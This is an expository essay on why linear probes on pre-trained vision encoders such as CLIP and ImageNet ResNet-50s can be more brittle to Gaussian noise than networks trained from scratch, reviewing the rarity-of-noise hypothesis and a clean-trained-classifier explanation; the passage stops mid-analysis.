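# Why pre-trained vision models can be more brittle than models trained from scratch under novel distribution shifts

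## Pre-training, linear probing and distribution shifts of different strength

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, called weights, are learned from example images. Pre-training means training a network on a large general dataset before adapting it to the task of interest, called the downstream task. It usually makes the classifier more accurate and less sensitive to differences between its training images and the images it is later used on. In one exception, faint random noise in the pixels did far more damage to pre-trained networks than to networks trained from scratch, which start from random weights and learn only from the task's own data.

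### The encoder and the final layer

*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a family of networks that includes ResNet-50. A photograph of a whippet, a slender breed of dog, enters ResNet-50 as a square of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers in all. Successive layers transform these numbers, and the last block of layers produces 2,048 values at each position of a 7 by 7 grid. The network then averages each value over the 49 positions, which gives a list of 2,048 numbers called the features. The part of the network that turns the image into this list is the encoder.

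The final linear layer does much less. It has 2,048 weights and one constant for each category. To score a category, it multiplies each feature by its weight, then adds up the products and the constant. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, such as 0.85 for whippet, 0.10 for Italian greyhound, and the remaining 0.05 spread across the other 998 ImageNet categories.

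Let h be the list of features, and let w₁ and w₂ be the final layer's weights for whippet and greyhound. Ignoring constants, the model scores whippet above greyhound by a margin of (w₁ − w₂)·h. If noise in the pixels changes the features by δ, the margin changes by (w₁ − w₂)·δ, and the answer flips if this change is negative and larger in magnitude than the original margin. A model can therefore be fragile because a little noise changes the encoder's features a lot, or because the final layer puts heavy weight on the features that change.

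### What ImageNet and CLIP training optimise

ImageNet here means the dataset of a yearly recognition contest, described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). The organisers gathered candidate photographs from Flickr and other search engines and paid online workers to confirm that each one showed the intended object. The training set has 1,281,167 photographs in 1,000 categories, with between 732 and 1,300 per category and one label per photograph. The labels are clean, as a manual check of 1,500 test images found only five errors.

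Training on ImageNet starts from random weights. For each photograph, the network produces its 1,000 probabilities, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label. An optimiser adjusts all the weights, encoder and final layer together, in small steps that lower the average penalty. During training, He and colleagues also rescaled, cropped and mirrored the photographs and shifted their colours, but they did not add pixel noise. Someone reusing the network for another task discards the 1,000-way final layer and keeps the encoder.

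CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, matches images with text instead of using a fixed list of categories. For *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 400 million image-text pairs from the web, searching for text that contained one of 500,000 query terms and keeping at most 20,000 pairs per query. They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers of the same length, and the cosine of the angle between the two lists measures how closely an image and a caption match.

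The training problem is a matching game. A batch holds 32,768 images and their 32,768 captions, which allows more than a billion pairings, of which only 32,768 are right. For image i, write s(i, j) for its scaled similarity to caption j. The penalty is

−log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ],

which is small when the image agrees with its own caption much better than with all the others. A mirror-image penalty makes each caption pick out its image, and the loss is the average of the two. Mathematically this is close to the ImageNet penalty, with the captions of the batch standing in for the categories. A random square crop was the only variation that Radford and colleagues applied to the images, so here too nobody added noise on purpose.

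The two objectives reward different features. Training on ImageNet does not reward an encoder for distinguishing between things that share a label, and Radford and colleagues point out that ImageNet has a single label for all traffic and street signs. They suspect this is why a linear classifier on CLIP features beat one on the features of the best ImageNet model by 14.7 percentage points on German traffic signs. Their explanation is plausible, but it is speculative and concerns only one dataset.

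### Three routes to a working classifier

Handwritten digit recognition, a task with ten categories and its own training set, illustrates the difference between three training methods. Training from scratch starts with random weights and adjusts all of them on the digits. Full fine-tuning also adjusts every weight, but the encoder starts from its pre-trained values and only the new ten-way final layer is newly initialised. Linear probing freezes the encoder at its pre-trained values and trains only the final layer. In a ResNet-50, that layer has 10 × 2,048 weights and ten biases, or 20,490 of the network's roughly 25 million parameters, so linear probing fits fewer than one parameter in a thousand to the digits.

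Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018), in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared training from scratch, full fine-tuning and a linear classifier on frozen features, using 16 network designs and 12 datasets with ordinary test images. Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of the 192 combinations of network and dataset, and it beat the linear classifier in 179. The size of the advantage varied a good deal. It was only 0.6 percentage points on a dataset of car models, where their best network reached 92.7% from scratch and 93.3% with fine-tuning.

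Although fine-tuning is more accurate, a linear probe takes less compute. Radford and colleagues also used probes to judge the quality of pre-training. Fine-tuning can repair weak features as it adapts them, which can hide the failure of pre-training to produce good ones. A linear classifier has too little freedom to do this, so a probe is a stricter test of the features the encoder already provides. An encoder that does poorly with a probe may therefore still do well after fine-tuning.

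It also makes a comparison between a linear probe and a network trained from scratch hard to interpret, because two things change at once:

| | The task's data train all weights | The task's data train only the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| **Random starting weights** | Training from scratch | Classifier on a random, frozen encoder |
| **Pre-trained starting weights** | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing |

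Comparing linear probing with training from scratch means moving along the diagonal of the table, so both the starting weights and whether the encoder is trained change at once. If the probe does worse, the cause may be the pre-trained weights, or it may be that the encoder was not adapted to digits. Full fine-tuning is the natural control. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) note in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* that fine-tuning and training from scratch minimise the same loss on the same data and differ only in their starting weights. Comparing these two methods therefore isolates the effect of pre-training, while comparing fine-tuning with linear probing isolates the effect of freezing the encoder.

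### Distribution shift and its degrees

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or adapt a model and the data it is later used on. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry, 2024) gives the example of a tumour detector that is trained on tissue slides from one hospital and performs poorly on slides from another. This kind of shift is already present in the data, but experimenters can also create synthetic shifts by altering existing images.

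A corruption alters an image without changing its correct label, so a noisy photograph of a whippet is still labelled a whippet. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard collection of corruptions. It applies 15 types, including Gaussian noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet's validation photographs at five levels of severity. These corruptions do not depend on the network being tested, unlike adversarial perturbations, which an attacker computes to fool a particular classifier.

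The strength of a shift matters as much as its type. In *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2023) number the degrees of a shift upwards from D0, the clean images. Each step adds 0.08 to the standard deviation of the noise in their noise experiments, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, and rotates the image by another 10° in their rotation experiments. The numbers only rank the strengths of one type of shift, so D3 of noise and D3 of rotation cannot be treated as equally severe.

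Testing at a single degree can give the wrong idea of which network is more robust. The accuracies below, in per cent, are invented:

| | D0 | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 98 | 96 | 91 | 72 | 49 |
| Network B | 92 | 88 | 84 | 75 | 61 |

An experimenter who tests only at D2 will report that A is more robust by seven points, while one who tests only at D4 will report that B is more robust by twelve. Averaging over D1 to D4 hides this reversal, since both networks average exactly 77%. If A is the network trained from scratch and B is the pre-trained one, the accuracy gap (A's accuracy minus B's at the same degree) is 6, 8, 7, −3 and −12 points from D0 to D4.

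Reversals like this do occur. Li and colleagues trained a small network on digits with a range of methods, including CAD and Mixup, which both aim to produce classifiers that generalize to new kinds of data. For each method, they averaged the scores of the three models that did best at noise level D4. CAD led at that level, with 94.1% against Mixup's 93.2%, but Mixup led at D5, the next level up, with 84.1% against 78.7%. CAD's lead at D4 is within the spread between runs, so the two methods are better described as tied there, but a test at D4 alone would still have missed the difference at D5. Li and colleagues make the same complaint about benchmarks that report only a total over several strengths. ImageNet-C's headline score is such a total, since it sums a network's errors over the five severities. For adversarial perturbations, *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from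 a global perspective* (2020) likewise recommends using whole curves rather than scores at one strength.

Clean accuracy is also an unreliable guide to performance under shift. In *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?*, Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) fitted linear probes on 15 frozen encoders to classify white blood cells, then tested them on images from other laboratories. On images from the original source, all 15 scored between 0.98 and 0.997 out of 1, so their ranking reflected only small differences. The encoder that ranked first on those images fell to tenth on the dataset with the largest shift, where it scored 0.552 and the best encoder scored 0.704.

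### Effective robustness and the usual expectation

Even when the strength of the shift is fixed, it is hard to compare models fairly, because a network that is more accurate on clean images tends to be more accurate on shifted ones too, even if it is no more robust in any other sense. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on ordinary images to 75% under the shift, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second is still one point more accurate under the shift, but it has lost 14 points while the first has lost five.

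Their remedy is effective robustness: accuracy under shift beyond what a model's ordinary accuracy predicts. They plot ordinary against shifted accuracy for many standard models, which mostly fall close to a line once both axes are on a log-odds scale, and read off β(x), the shifted accuracy to expect from a model with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = shifted accuracy of f − β(ordinary accuracy of f).

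If a pre-trained network scores 90% on ordinary images and 76% under the shift, and networks trained from scratch with the same 90% typically score 70% under the shift, the pre-trained network has an effective robustness of 76 − 70 = 6 points.

When two networks have the same clean accuracy, β is the same for both, so the difference in their effective robustness is the accuracy gap with its sign reversed. When clean accuracies differ, the measure depends on how well the line fits, and *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) gives examples of shifts that do not follow a line. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) points out that the original definition relies on a single ordinary test set. Which test set should count as ordinary is less obvious when models were trained on different data, as a CLIP encoder and a from-scratch network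 were.

People expect pre-training to improve robustness, both by this measure and by simpler ones. A training set of a million photographs, or 400 million, contains far more variety than a small downstream dataset, so an encoder trained on it should have more stable features. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe pre-training as a widely used way to build models that withstand distribution shift, but stress that the benefit varies from shift to shift. Some recent work supports the expectation. In *nnFoundation* (2026), a study of three-dimensional medical scans, pre-training added 4.5 points under shift compared with training from scratch. However, according to *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), researchers have studied how large pre-trained encoders respond to adversarial attacks much more than how they respond to ordinary corruptions.

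Li and colleagues reasoned that if large-scale pre-training yields generally more robust features, a classifier built on those features should beat a network trained from scratch over a broad range of shift degrees. On noisy digits they found the reverse. They tested ResNet-50s and transformers, a newer type of network, with encoders pre-trained on ImageNet or taken from CLIP. On clean digits, these networks were about as accurate as networks of the same general design trained from scratch. At D1, the mildest noise, the CLIP ResNet-50 fell from 98.1% to 55.4% and the ImageNet ResNet-50 lost 58.6 points, while the ResNet-50 trained from scratch lost fewer than three. But their pre-trained networks were linear probes, so the comparison varied both the starting weights and how much of the network was trained. It therefore can't show whether the pre-trained weights themselves made the networks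 brittle or whether the problem was how the experiment used them.

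## The view that the corruption was too rare in the pre-training data

Li and colleagues proposed that Gaussian noise hurt their pre-trained networks because pre-training had exposed the encoders to little of it. This noise, which changes every pixel by an independent random amount, is very rare in ImageNet and in the images OpenAI used to train CLIP. Li and colleagues used rotation as a comparison because they considered it a more common kind of variation. On rotated digits, the pre-trained networks were only slightly worse than networks trained from scratch at small and moderate angles, and much better at large ones.

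They also pointed to a second factor, the distance between the pre-training data and the downstream task. Their evidence came from linear probes on photographs of 15 bird species. ImageNet encoders were more robust than CLIP encoders to both noise and reduced resolution, and the difference widened as the shift got stronger. But the 15 species are ImageNet categories, so the ImageNet encoders had already trained on labelled photographs of them. Rarity alone also doesn't easily explain the resolution result, because small, blurry pictures are presumably more common on the web than in ImageNet, yet CLIP's encoders did worse on them.

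### How rarity could make an encoder fragile

Pre-training lowers a penalty averaged over all the training images. If a share p of those images is noisy, the average is

L = (1 − p) · L_clean + p · L_noisy.

Suppose p, the fraction of pre-training images that are noisy, is one in 10,000. An encoder that reduced its loss on noisy images by 1 would lower the average loss by only 0.0001, so training does almost nothing to limit δ, the change that noise makes to the features.

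"Rare" could mean a small share of the training images or a small number of them. If one photograph in 10,000 were noisy, a figure chosen only for illustration, ImageNet would contain about 128 noisy photographs and CLIP's dataset about 40,000. The two encoders should handle noise equally badly if the share matters, but CLIP's should do much better if the number does.

Whether the noise was rare in pre-training also depends on its strength. The mildest noise in the digit experiments has a standard deviation of 0.08, or about 20 of the 255 steps between black and white. Real photographs contain some noise, and Li and colleagues note that pictures taken in the dark have more of it, but shrinking a photograph to the encoder's input size removes much of this noise. Averaging n pixels with independent noise of standard deviation σ leaves noise of σ/√n. Shrinking a photograph from 896 to 224 pixels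 wide averages about 16 pixels into one, which reduces noise of 0.08 to 0.02. Noise as strong as D1 could therefore be rare in training even if grainy photographs are common online.

### Why noise and rotation cannot isolate rarity

Rarity would explain the rotation result, but so could the different ways noise and rotation change an image. Noise disturbs the fine detail around every pixel without moving the overall shape, while rotation moves the shape but leaves the strokes clean. An encoder that relies on fine detail would handle rotation better than noise even if both were equally rare in its training data.

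The accuracy gap also depends on how well the network trained from scratch performs. That network learned only from upright digits, so large rotations are a severe test for it, and its low accuracy may account for some of the pre-trained networks' advantage at large angles. Rotation and noise also have no common scale, so a moderate rotation is not comparable to a moderate amount of noise.

Li and colleagues also assumed, without counting, that rotated images are more common than noisy ones. To isolate the effect of rarity, an experimenter would need either many kinds of shift with known frequencies or one kind whose frequency they can set during training.

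### Evidence that exposure matters

The best evidence for the rarity hypothesis comes from an experiment that controlled the training images. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues trained networks based on ResNet-50 from scratch to sort photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. They trained each network on one type of distorted image, then tested it on all the types.

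The networks beat human observers by a wide margin on the distortion they had trained on. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, and uniform noise adds a random amount to each pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on either one was close to chance on the other.

Training on a wider range of distortions did not make networks robust to a type of noise they had not seen. Geirhos and colleagues trained two more networks, one on every distortion in their set except uniform noise and the other on every distortion except salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the missing noise was 11 to 14%, compared with more than 70% for a network that had trained on it. The uniform-noise images were also grey and low in contrast, but the network had trained on grey images and low-contrast images separately, so those changes do not explain the failure.

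This supports Li and colleagues because it shows that exposure to a type of noise can make a difference of more than 50 percentage points with the same network design and source photographs. It also shows that the benefit can be specific to that type of noise. Film grain, sensor noise and compression artefacts in the pre-training images might do little to prepare an encoder for independent Gaussian noise, which could be effectively new to it even after training on many imperfect pictures.

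Geirhos and colleagues did not study transfer from one task to another, though. For large-scale pre-training, the main evidence that the data matter comes from work on CLIP. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five of the differences between CLIP and earlier ImageNet networks as possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the number of training images, where the images came from, the use of captions in training, the use of text prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

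One test compared two ways of training a ResNet-50 on the same 463,622 ImageNet photographs. The first used CLIP's matching loss with captions taken from the original Flickr text, which had been recovered for each photograph, and the second used ordinary category labels. The two kinds of model followed roughly the same line when plotted by ordinary and shifted accuracy, and neither came close to the effective robustness of OpenAI's models. Captions therefore did not improve robustness when the images stayed the same.

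They then tried the opposite, keeping CLIP-style data but removing most of the language. They first trained an encoder on the images alone from YFCC-15M, a set of nearly 15 million captioned Flickr images, by having it match altered copies of the same picture. Next, they fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet category. The resulting model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the captions. Its effective robustness was also similar to CLIP's.

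More than a hundred prompt variations did not explain the robustness either, nor did other contrastive losses applied to ImageNet. Earlier studies had shown that training on a random subset of the same data lowers accuracy but does not change effective robustness. Fang and colleagues concluded that the source of the images was the main cause of the robustness.

If CLIP's training images determine which shifts it can handle, its failures may come from gaps in those images. However, Fang and colleagues studied only natural shifts, such as sketches, artworks and unusual viewpoints, and deliberately left out computer-made ones such as Gaussian noise. Their result therefore supports the general idea behind the hypothesis but not the specific claim about noise.

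### The share of the data seems to matter more than the number

*Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) extended this work to six web sources, each with at least five million image-text pairs, and found that none was best for every shift. Models trained on images from Shutterstock, a stock photography site, did best on sketches. Models trained on RedCaps, collected from the discussion site Reddit, had the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, a test set of household objects in unusual positions and settings. On ImageNet-V2, a new test set collected in the same way as the original, all six sources gave the same trend. So a source can help with one shift and do nothing for another, as one would expect if robustness depends on training on similar images.

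They also mixed the two sources, gradually replacing YFCC images with LAION images while keeping the total at 15 million pairs. The trend relating ordinary accuracy to accuracy under shift moved smoothly from the YFCC line to the LAION line, and a mixture was less robust than the better of its two sources. Using all 30 million pairs, 15 million from each source, gave nearly the same trend as using 7.5 million from each, so doubling the number of useful images did not help when their share stayed the same.

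If noise behaves in the same way, 40,000 noisy images among 400 million would protect CLIP no more than 128 among 1.28 million would protect an ImageNet encoder. That would explain why CLIP's much larger dataset did not protect it. This is an extrapolation, because Nguyen and colleagues also excluded artificial noise and blur, and because they did not fit linear probes but measured the zero-shot accuracy of CLIP models, which classify an image by comparing it with the names of the categories.

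### How much robustness survives without similar images

Similarity to the training data explains only part of CLIP's accuracy. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) measured how closely each test image resembled its nearest match in LAION, using the cosine similarity between the two images' CLIP features. On ImageNet-Sketch, a test set of black-and-white drawings, CLIP correctly classified 35% of the sketches with no close match (a similarity of 0.38) and up to 69% of those with near-duplicates.

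That pattern fits the rarity hypothesis, but it could also arise because some sketches are both easier to recognise and more common. To test this, Mayilvahanan and colleagues retrained the model on a reduced dataset. They started with about 201 million image-text pairs, including the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, they deleted every LAION image that was more similar to it than the closest ImageNet photograph was. This removed 8.3 million images and left a training set no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet is.

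Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Networks trained only on ImageNet score about 14% on the sketches when their ordinary accuracy is the same, so the retrained CLIP kept a lead of about 30 percentage points even without the closest matches. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the same procedure lowered accuracy only from 72.9% to 69.5%.

This result is hard to reconcile with a strict version of the rarity hypothesis, in which an encoder withstands only what it has trained on. Broad training data seem to produce some general robustness as well. But the deletion was narrow. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of cats and chairs could stay in the training set, so the retrained model still trained on many sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this. They considered removing an entire style, but that would have required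 a nearly perfect detector and a clear rule for borderline cases such as tattoos or small drawings on objects. If Gaussian noise is almost absent from the pre-training data, it is rarer there than sketches were after pruning.

### The networks trained from scratch had seen no noise either

A more basic problem is that the rarity hypothesis can explain why pre-training failed to help against noise, but needs some further assumption to explain why it did worse than no pre-training. The networks trained from scratch that did so well on noisy digits had learned only from clean digits, so p was zero for them. The pre-trained networks had seen at least as much noise and still lost more accuracy.

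One possible assumption is that learning from photographs makes a network depend on finer detail than learning from digits does. A network may need small differences in shape and texture, which noise easily hides, to tell a whippet from an Italian greyhound, while broad strokes are enough to tell a 1 from an 8. The lack of noisy images in pre-training would then leave this dependence on fine detail uncorrected, and a frozen encoder would still have it when applied to digits.

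The results of Geirhos and colleagues fit this account, since their network trained from scratch on clean colour photographs was near chance on both kinds of noise. Training from scratch evidently doesn't protect a network that recognises photographs, so the important difference may be between photographs and digits. But the noise in those tests was of intermediate difficulty for the experiment as a whole and was not matched to the mild noise at D1.

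Some of Li and colleagues' own evidence suggests otherwise. They used Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence a network's answer, to examine small networks trained from scratch on digits. The one trained in the ordinary way relied on local features that strong noise easily corrupts. It had four layers and was trained on clean and slightly noisy digits, so the result is weak evidence about a ResNet-50 trained only on clean ones. But it shows that a network trained on digits doesn't necessarily learn to rely on broad strokes.

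### LAION-C and the claim that noise is already common

Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, dispute the premise that noise is rare in web-scale training data. They argue that datasets such as LAION already contain noise, blur and compression artefacts, so ImageNet-C no longer tests how models handle unfamiliar corruptions, and a high score on it might only reflect familiarity. If they are right about noise, lack of exposure is a poor explanation for CLIP's failure on noisy digits. For ImageNet, however, they too treat noise and blur as absent from the training photographs.

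They designed six new distortions to be unlikely even in web data:

- Mosaic replaces each tile of the photograph with another picture of similar colour.
- Glitched shifts strips of the image sideways and separates the colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the photograph as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with overlapping circles, squares and stars.
- Stickers pastes small patches from other photographs on top.
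- Luminance Checkerboard makes neighbouring squares much lighter or darker.

Each distortion comes in five strengths. The benchmark has 273 photographs in each of 16 broad categories, which yield more than 130,000 distorted images. Li, Klein and colleagues tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people completed 11,400 trials in a laboratory, looking at each image for 2.5 seconds and then picking one of the 16 categories.

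The researchers also fine-tuned one large vision transformer that had already had CLIP-style training on LAION and further training on ImageNet. They used about 336,000 ImageNet training photographs with the six distortions applied. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five strengths. EVA-G, a very large pre-trained network, had the highest overall score.

| Distortion | Best person | EVA-G | Transformer before fine-tuning | Transformer after fine-tuning |
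|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 58.0 | 48.8 | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Glitched | 78.7 | 70.8 | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Vertical Lines | 55.3 | 53.6 | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric Shapes | 40.4 | 81.0 | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Stickers | 35.7 | 53.4 | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Luminance Checkerboard | 63.4 | 97.2 | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The fine-tuning figures for Geometric Shapes and Stickers are uncertain because the paper's summary does not match the averages of its accuracy results at each distortion strength. Before fine-tuning, those results average about 12% for Geometric Shapes and 45% for Stickers, but the summary lists 64.4% and 24.6%. For the other four distortions, the averages closely match the summary.

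Fine-tuning on the exact distortions helped a great deal. It raised accuracy on Vertical Lines by 42 points and lowered accuracy on undistorted photographs only from 99.8% to 99.2%. Geirhos and colleagues had likewise found seven years earlier that a network can learn to handle a strange distortion by training on it. Li, Klein and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model handles the distortions with cues that people would not use.

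The results before fine-tuning are harder to reconcile with the rarity hypothesis. EVA-G averaged 67.5% over the six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. The best person scored higher than every listed model on Mosaic and, by half a point, on Glitched, but the best models scored higher on the other four. The models had probably never trained on anything like these images, so a new distortion does not always make a pre-trained model brittle. EVA-G's scores also ranged from 48.8% to 97.2%, even though all six distortions were supposed to be new.

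The older networks did much worse; a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet averaged 19.9%. All of these tests used photographs of ImageNet objects, so they don't show how a frozen encoder would do on digits, a task much further from its training.

### Does LAION-C show that noise is common?

Li, Klein and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that ImageNet-C is more familiar to web-trained models than their own benchmark is. One is a search of LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, which easily found pictures that resembled the corruptions. This shows that such pictures exist, but not how many there are, and a search of 400 million images will find examples of almost anything. If only their share of the dataset matters, as the mixing experiments suggest, a few thousand examples would make little difference. And OpenAI trained the CLIP encoders in the digit experiments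 on a private dataset, not on LAION.

Their second argument is that models do much better on ImageNet-C, where average accuracy stays near or above 60% even as the corruptions get stronger, than on LAION-C, where it falls steeply. But as they acknowledge, a high score can mean either that the test is familiar or that the model generalises well, so the scores don't show which explanation is right. The designers also tuned LAION-C so that, at the highest corruption strength, people or a standard vision transformer could only guess, which makes it hard whether or not it is unfamiliar.

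The third argument uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which compares two collections of images through an encoder's features. If the features of the two collections have means μ₁ and μ₂ and covariances Σ₁ and Σ₂, the distance is

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

A lower value means the encoder represents the collections more similarly. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

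This supports the claim that the new distortions are stranger overall, but it is weak evidence about noise. ImageNet-C mixes noise with other corruptions, so fog or JPEG compression could lower the overall distance even if the distance for Gaussian noise alone were large. Part of the 40 must come from ordinary differences in content between LAION and ImageNet photographs. The encoder was itself a CLIP model, so FID depends on both how unusual a distortion is and how sensitive CLIP's training made it to that distortion. FID also compares whole collections, so it can't be used to determine what fraction of LAION is noisy.

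Both sides could be right about the facts they actually have. Noisy images clearly exist in LAION, and they may still be very rare.

### Attempts to count

A count of noisy images in the pre-training data would help test this view, but the existing counts measure something else. *Visual Data-Type Understanding Does Not Emerge from Scaling Vision-Language Models* (Udandarao, Burg and colleagues, 2024) tested whether 39 models that combine images and text could recognise how a picture had been altered. The pictures were of animals and covered 27 kinds of alteration or style, including Gaussian noise, rotation and cartoon versions. CLIP-type models had to choose the matching description, such as "a blurred image of an animal".

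For each alteration, the score was the rate of correct detections minus the rate of false alarms, so 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models did reasonably well on cartoons and sketches but poorly on noise and rotation. Among the CLIP-type models, larger ones were only slightly better. The largest models of the other type, which generate text word by word, did significantly worse than the smaller CLIP-type ones. By extrapolation, a model would need more than a trillion parameters to average 0.7.

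Udandarao and colleagues connected these results to the pre-training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a paper on how often concepts occur in training sets, reports that they found a rough correlation between the frequency of certain alterations in LAION-2B and CLIP's ability to identify them. This is some evidence that an alteration's rarity in the training data affects the model. The results don't support the contrast that Li, Hong and colleagues drew in the digit experiments, because the models had trouble identifying rotation as well as noise.

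However, identifying noise is different from recognising a digit through it. If an encoder removed all trace of noise from its features (δ = 0 in the earlier notation), it would be perfectly robust to the noise, but its features could not be used to detect it. An encoder that scores poorly at identifying noise could therefore be either very robust to it or very fragile.

The larger study of concept frequency doesn't fill the gap. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* compares how often 4,029 concepts from 27 downstream datasets appear in pre-training datasets, including LAION-400M, with how well models handle them. To count the concepts in text, the researchers extracted the nouns from the captions and recorded which captions contained each one. That method works for a concept like "whippet" but would not work for image noise, because few people mention the grain when they caption a photograph,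 and the word "noise" usually refers to sound.

A better method would estimate noise from the pixels instead of the captions. Researchers could draw a random sample from ImageNet or LAION, shrink each image to the encoder's input size and count how many have noise of at least 0.08. If none of 100,000 sampled images had that much noise, the true share would be below about 3 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. The main difficulty would be distinguishing noise from real fine texture such as gravel or fur. Researchers could not check OpenAI's private dataset this way, but a count for LAION would at least test the premise for the open versions of CLIP.

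### Changing the share of noisy images

Even a good count would leave the cause uncertain, because datasets with more noisy images differ in other ways too. A decisive experiment would vary only the share of noisy images in pre-training. One could train several encoders on the same photographs with the same labels, adding Gaussian noise to 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% of the photographs. One would then fit a linear classifier to each encoder's features on clean digits and test it at noise levels from D0 to D10. If rarity is the main cause, the accuracy gap at D1 should shrink steadily as the share of noisy photographs rises. A gap that was still wide at 10% would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

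A second set of encoders could train on the same shares of rotated photographs. Testing both sets on noisy and on rotated digits would remove the weakness of the original comparison, because each kind of shift would appear in the training data at the same known frequencies. If rarity explains the brittleness, training on either corruption should help mainly against that corruption.

Existing experiments have used parts of this design. Nguyen and colleagues varied the share of data from one source while keeping the total fixed, but the sources differed in many ways and the tests contained no artificial noise. Geirhos and colleagues controlled the noise, including mixtures in which half the training images had uniform noise, but they trained and tested on the same task. An experiment combining the two approaches could use ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs instead of hundreds of millions of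 web images, because ImageNet encoders were also brittle on noisy digits.

If training on noise shrank the gap, that would show that exposure to noise helps, but not that a lack of noise in pre-training originally caused the gap. The training might have repaired a weakness that came from somewhere else, such as the way the network scales its input. Researchers could check for such causes by varying the input scaling or the classifier of the encoder trained with no added noise, while keeping its pre-training data the same. If either change closed most of the gap, the shortage of noisy photographs could not be the whole explanation.

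## The view that a classifier fitted on clean images reads fragile features

Li and colleagues fitted their linear probes only on clean digits, then tested them on noisy ones. This suggests another explanation for the brittleness. The features of a noisy digit may still contain enough information to recognise it, but the classifier may rely on the features that noise changes most.

### How clean training produces a fragile classifier

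To tell a 1 from an 8, the classifier uses the score w·h, where h is the image's feature vector and w is the weights for 1 minus the weights for 8. The score is positive for a 1 and negative for an 8. Training adjusts w to lower the penalty on clean images, so two features that separate the clean digits equally well end up with equal weights, even if noise barely changes one and greatly changes the other.

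Training on noisy images would treat the two features differently. Suppose noise changes the features by δ, which averages to zero. To second order, the average penalty is then

clean penalty + ½ · p(1 − p) · Var(w·δ),

where p is the probability the classifier gives to the correct digit and Var(w·δ) is the variance that noise adds to the score. The second term makes it costly to put weight on features that noise disturbs. When all the training images are clean, that term is missing. A standard penalty on large weights is a poor substitute, because it treats stable and fragile features alike.

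The term is also missing when a network trains from scratch on clean digits. But that network can change all its filters, including the first ones, which act directly on the pixels. If broad strokes are enough to tell the digits apart, the first filters can learn to average out much of the noise. A frozen encoder keeps the filters that worked for photographs. This explains only how the network trained from scratch could resist noise, since nothing forces it to learn averaging filters.

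A frozen encoder trained to tell whippets from fire engines might also give all white strokes on a black background nearly the same features. A linear probe could still separate the digits by magnifying the small differences between them, but it would magnify the effect of noise by the same factor. That would explain how the probe can match the accuracy of a network trained from scratch on clean digits and then fail at D1. Testing this conjecture would require comparing the distances between digits in feature space with the changes that noise causes.

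### A simple model of margin and sensitivity

A first-order model shows how this could produce an accuracy gap. Let m be the correct digit's margin on a clean image, s the standard deviation of the noise, and k the sensitivity of the margin to the pixels (the length of its gradient). Noise then adds a random amount to the margin with mean zero and standard deviation s·k. The classifier makes a mistake when this amount is below −m, so

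error ≈ Φ(−m / (s k)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The encoder and the classifier both affect k, because k = ‖Jᵀw‖, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the encoder's features with respect to the pixels and w is the classifier's weight vector. Large weights alone do no harm, since doubling w doubles both m and k and leaves the error unchanged.

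Suppose both networks have a margin of 2, but k is 5 for the network trained from scratch and 25 for the probe. These values are invented to illustrate the mechanism.

| Degree | s | Error from scratch | Error of the probe | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 0.08 | 0% | 16% | 16 points |
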